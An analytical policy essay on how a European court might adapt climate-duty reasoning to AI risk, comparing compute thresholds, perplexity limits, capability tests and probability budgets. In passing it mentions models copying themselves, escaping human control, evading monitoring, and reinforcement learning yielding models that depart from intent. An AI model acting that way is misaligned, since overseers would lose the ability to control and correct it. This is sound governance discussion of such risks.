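The EU's AI Act uses a numerical threshold to help identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning serious, large-scale risk that comes from a model's advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations), and it places extra duties on the developers of systemic-risk models. The preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems in keeping models under human control.

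Developers of these models must:

- test them, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU;
- report serious incidents;
- keep the models secure.

Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to enforce them a year later.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations takes on more duties but can still train and sell it. The Act sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain after the developer meets those duties. Developers may show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they define their own risk levels and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. A climate law on the same pattern would let each power company propose its own emissions limit.

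The Act would help an applicant show that 27 countries accept the need for special rules on the most capable models. In the Swiss case, the Court used the EU's climate law for a similar comparison. But the Act, like the AI treaty, generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission enforces the systemic-risk rules, and the EU is not a party to the Convention, so nobody could complain to the Strasbourg court that the Commission was too lenient. An applicant would have to identify something her own government should also have done.

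### Counting computation

An AI equivalent of a carbon budget would need a measure that tracks harm and can be added up across countries, so that governments could share out the total.

Regulators like to count training computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is that the number of operations equals six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion fragments would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^25.

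Anyone can add up the computation that countries use, but the total is a poor measure of what their AI models can do. Training a hundred models with 10^23 operations each takes as much computation as training one model with 10^25, and the hundred models are probably far less capable. Governments could divide up computing time or advanced chips by treaty, but scientists cannot tell them what worldwide total would be safe.

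The connection with harm also weakens over time. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient every year, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. A model that needs 10^25 operations today would need 10^25 ÷ 3^t after *t* years:

| Years from now | Operations needed to match today's 10^25 model | What a fixed cap of 10^25 would allow, in today's terms |
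|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

After three years, a developer could stay under the cap and still train a model that would take 27 times as much computation today. To prevent this, regulators would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year, which would gradually bring smaller companies and universities under the rule. A carbon budget does not become less effective in this way, because a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2035 will warm the planet about as much as one emitted in 2025.

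The AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold as software and hardware improve. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models need a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for a duty that judges must enforce over decades.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI has suggested a measure that avoids this particular problem. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, then:

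loss = the average of −ln(*p*), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity is better. If new software lets a developer reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the computation, a limit on perplexity still applies at the same point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR's staff who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason.

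Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, propose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A court would need answers to all three questions. The proposal is also addressed to companies, whereas the climate duty rested on promises by states.

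Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, describes these drawbacks in detail.

He first objects that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz makes a similar point with OpenAI's own figures, which barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost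 three years later.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training methods in ways that worsen the score without weakening the model. Mowshowitz says scores are hard to compare even when companies don't cheat, because they use different data and split text into fragments differently.

Kaplan's third objection is the most worrying for a safety rule. A company that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan has an interest in the outcome because Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the scores support his first objection, and the third follows naturally from it.

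Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much a limit might slow AI progress. Among models whose weights are public, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best models' capability, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the most advanced companies followed the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a substantial delay, but models under the limit would keep getting more capable, whereas a country that stays within its carbon budget does not keep causing more warming.

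Recent changes in the pace of progress would also make it hard to set a timetable. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If regulators set a limit 0.1 below the current level, companies would reach it in about four and a half years at the old rate, but in less than eight months at the new one. Companies could therefore reach the limit before a parliament had passed the law it planned to prepare in the meantime.

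Perplexity scores from different companies also cannot be added into a world total, so governments would have nothing to divide among themselves.

### Testing what models can do

Tests of a trained model's abilities are less vulnerable to these objections, because they apply whether an ability came from more computation, better software or reinforcement learning. A government could, for example, bar companies from releasing a model that helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen unless outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. Kaplan likewise wants developers to track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring AI's share of a company's research, how well people oversee the company's agents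 and how it divides its computing power.

Capability thresholds track harm more closely than computation or perplexity does, but they have practical weaknesses. Most tests come after at least some of the training, and a model that fails a task may later succeed with better instructions or tools. An overall score can show that one model is more capable than another, but a ten-point rise may be harmless at one level and very dangerous at the next.

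A capability threshold, such as a limit on AI's ability to design a pathogen, applies to everyone, like a speed limit. Governments cannot divide it into national shares as they can a carbon budget, of which Switzerland can have 0.11%.

AI's lack of an equivalent to national carbon budgets may not matter for safety. Countries need carbon budgets because each one's emissions reduce what the others can emit, whereas a dangerous model is dangerous however careful other countries have been. But judges would lose a useful check. In the Swiss case, they could compare the country's plans with an equal share of the global carbon budget and see that the plans allowed too many emissions. With an AI threshold, they could only ask whether the country had set and enforced one, and a country without a frontier developer might have nobody to enforce it against.

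A limit on the probability of a catastrophe would work more like a carbon budget, because governments could divide it between countries and it would track the chance of harm by definition. Suppose governments agreed to tolerate a worldwide risk of 0.1% a year, and five developers caused all of it independently. Each could have 0.02%, because small probabilities nearly add up (1 − 0.9998^5 is about 0.1%). Nuclear regulators do something similar when they estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Engineers have seen thousands of pumps fail, but nobody has comparable figures for the ways in which a very capable model might escape human control. A developer could therefore claim to be within its 0.02%, and no inspector could prove otherwise.

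### An AI version of paragraph 550

No court has adapted the five points in paragraph 550 of KlimaSeniorinnen to AI. A version that used capability thresholds might look like this:

| Climate duty | Possible AI duty |
|---|---|
| (a) Set a timeline for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions still allowed | State which dangers the government will not accept, and the capabilities at which developers or users must add safeguards or stop |
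| (b) Set intermediate targets and pathways | Set earlier warning levels that trigger inspections or extra safeguards, whatever the date |
| (c) Provide evidence of compliance | Publish test results, incident reports and audits by people independent of the developer |
| (d) Keep targets up to date | Review the limits at fixed intervals, and after any serious incident or unexpected jump in capability |
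| (e) Act in good time | Have rules and inspectors in place before companies release or widely use models that reach the limits |

The second row departs most from the original. Climate targets are tied to dates because governments know roughly how fast they can replace boilers and power stations. With AI, the state has to respond to progress it does not control, so it makes more sense to tie targets to warning levels than to years.

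Suppose Austria decided that no AI agent may operate its electricity grid until independent testers have shown that engineers can always override it. Two years later, grid companies are using such agents, but the government has appointed no testers. Judges could rule that Austria had failed on points (c) and (e) without knowing anything about the probability of human extinction. They would find it much harder to say that Austria's rule had been too weak from the start.

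Points (c), (d) and (e) therefore keep nearly all of their content, but points (a) and (b) would apply only formally, because the government could set itself a lax limit. So the AI duty would be mostly procedural. A lax AI limit would not conflict with any treaty or scientific finding, whereas a lax Swiss climate target conflicted with the Paris Agreement and the IPCC's calculations.

A court can still find a violation when a state's duty is only procedural. The Court faulted Switzerland largely for gaps in its rules, without deciding how large the Swiss carbon budget should be. A government with no rules for the most dangerous uses of AI might lose a case for much the same reason.

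The gaps in Switzerland's climate regulation were serious because Switzerland had little freedom to decide whether to set climate targets. A state sued over AI risk could say that it had chosen to rely on the EU's rules and on existing laws for hospitals, banks and power companies. With no agreed limit to measure that choice against, the Court would probably treat it as within the state's wide margin of appreciation.

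This could change if European states agreed in a new treaty that nobody may release a model above a stated level of capability without specified safeguards. The Court would then have an accepted aim to enforce and would not need a quantity that adds up like carbon. The parties to the AI treaty could add such a rule to it, but enough states would have to ratify the treaty first.
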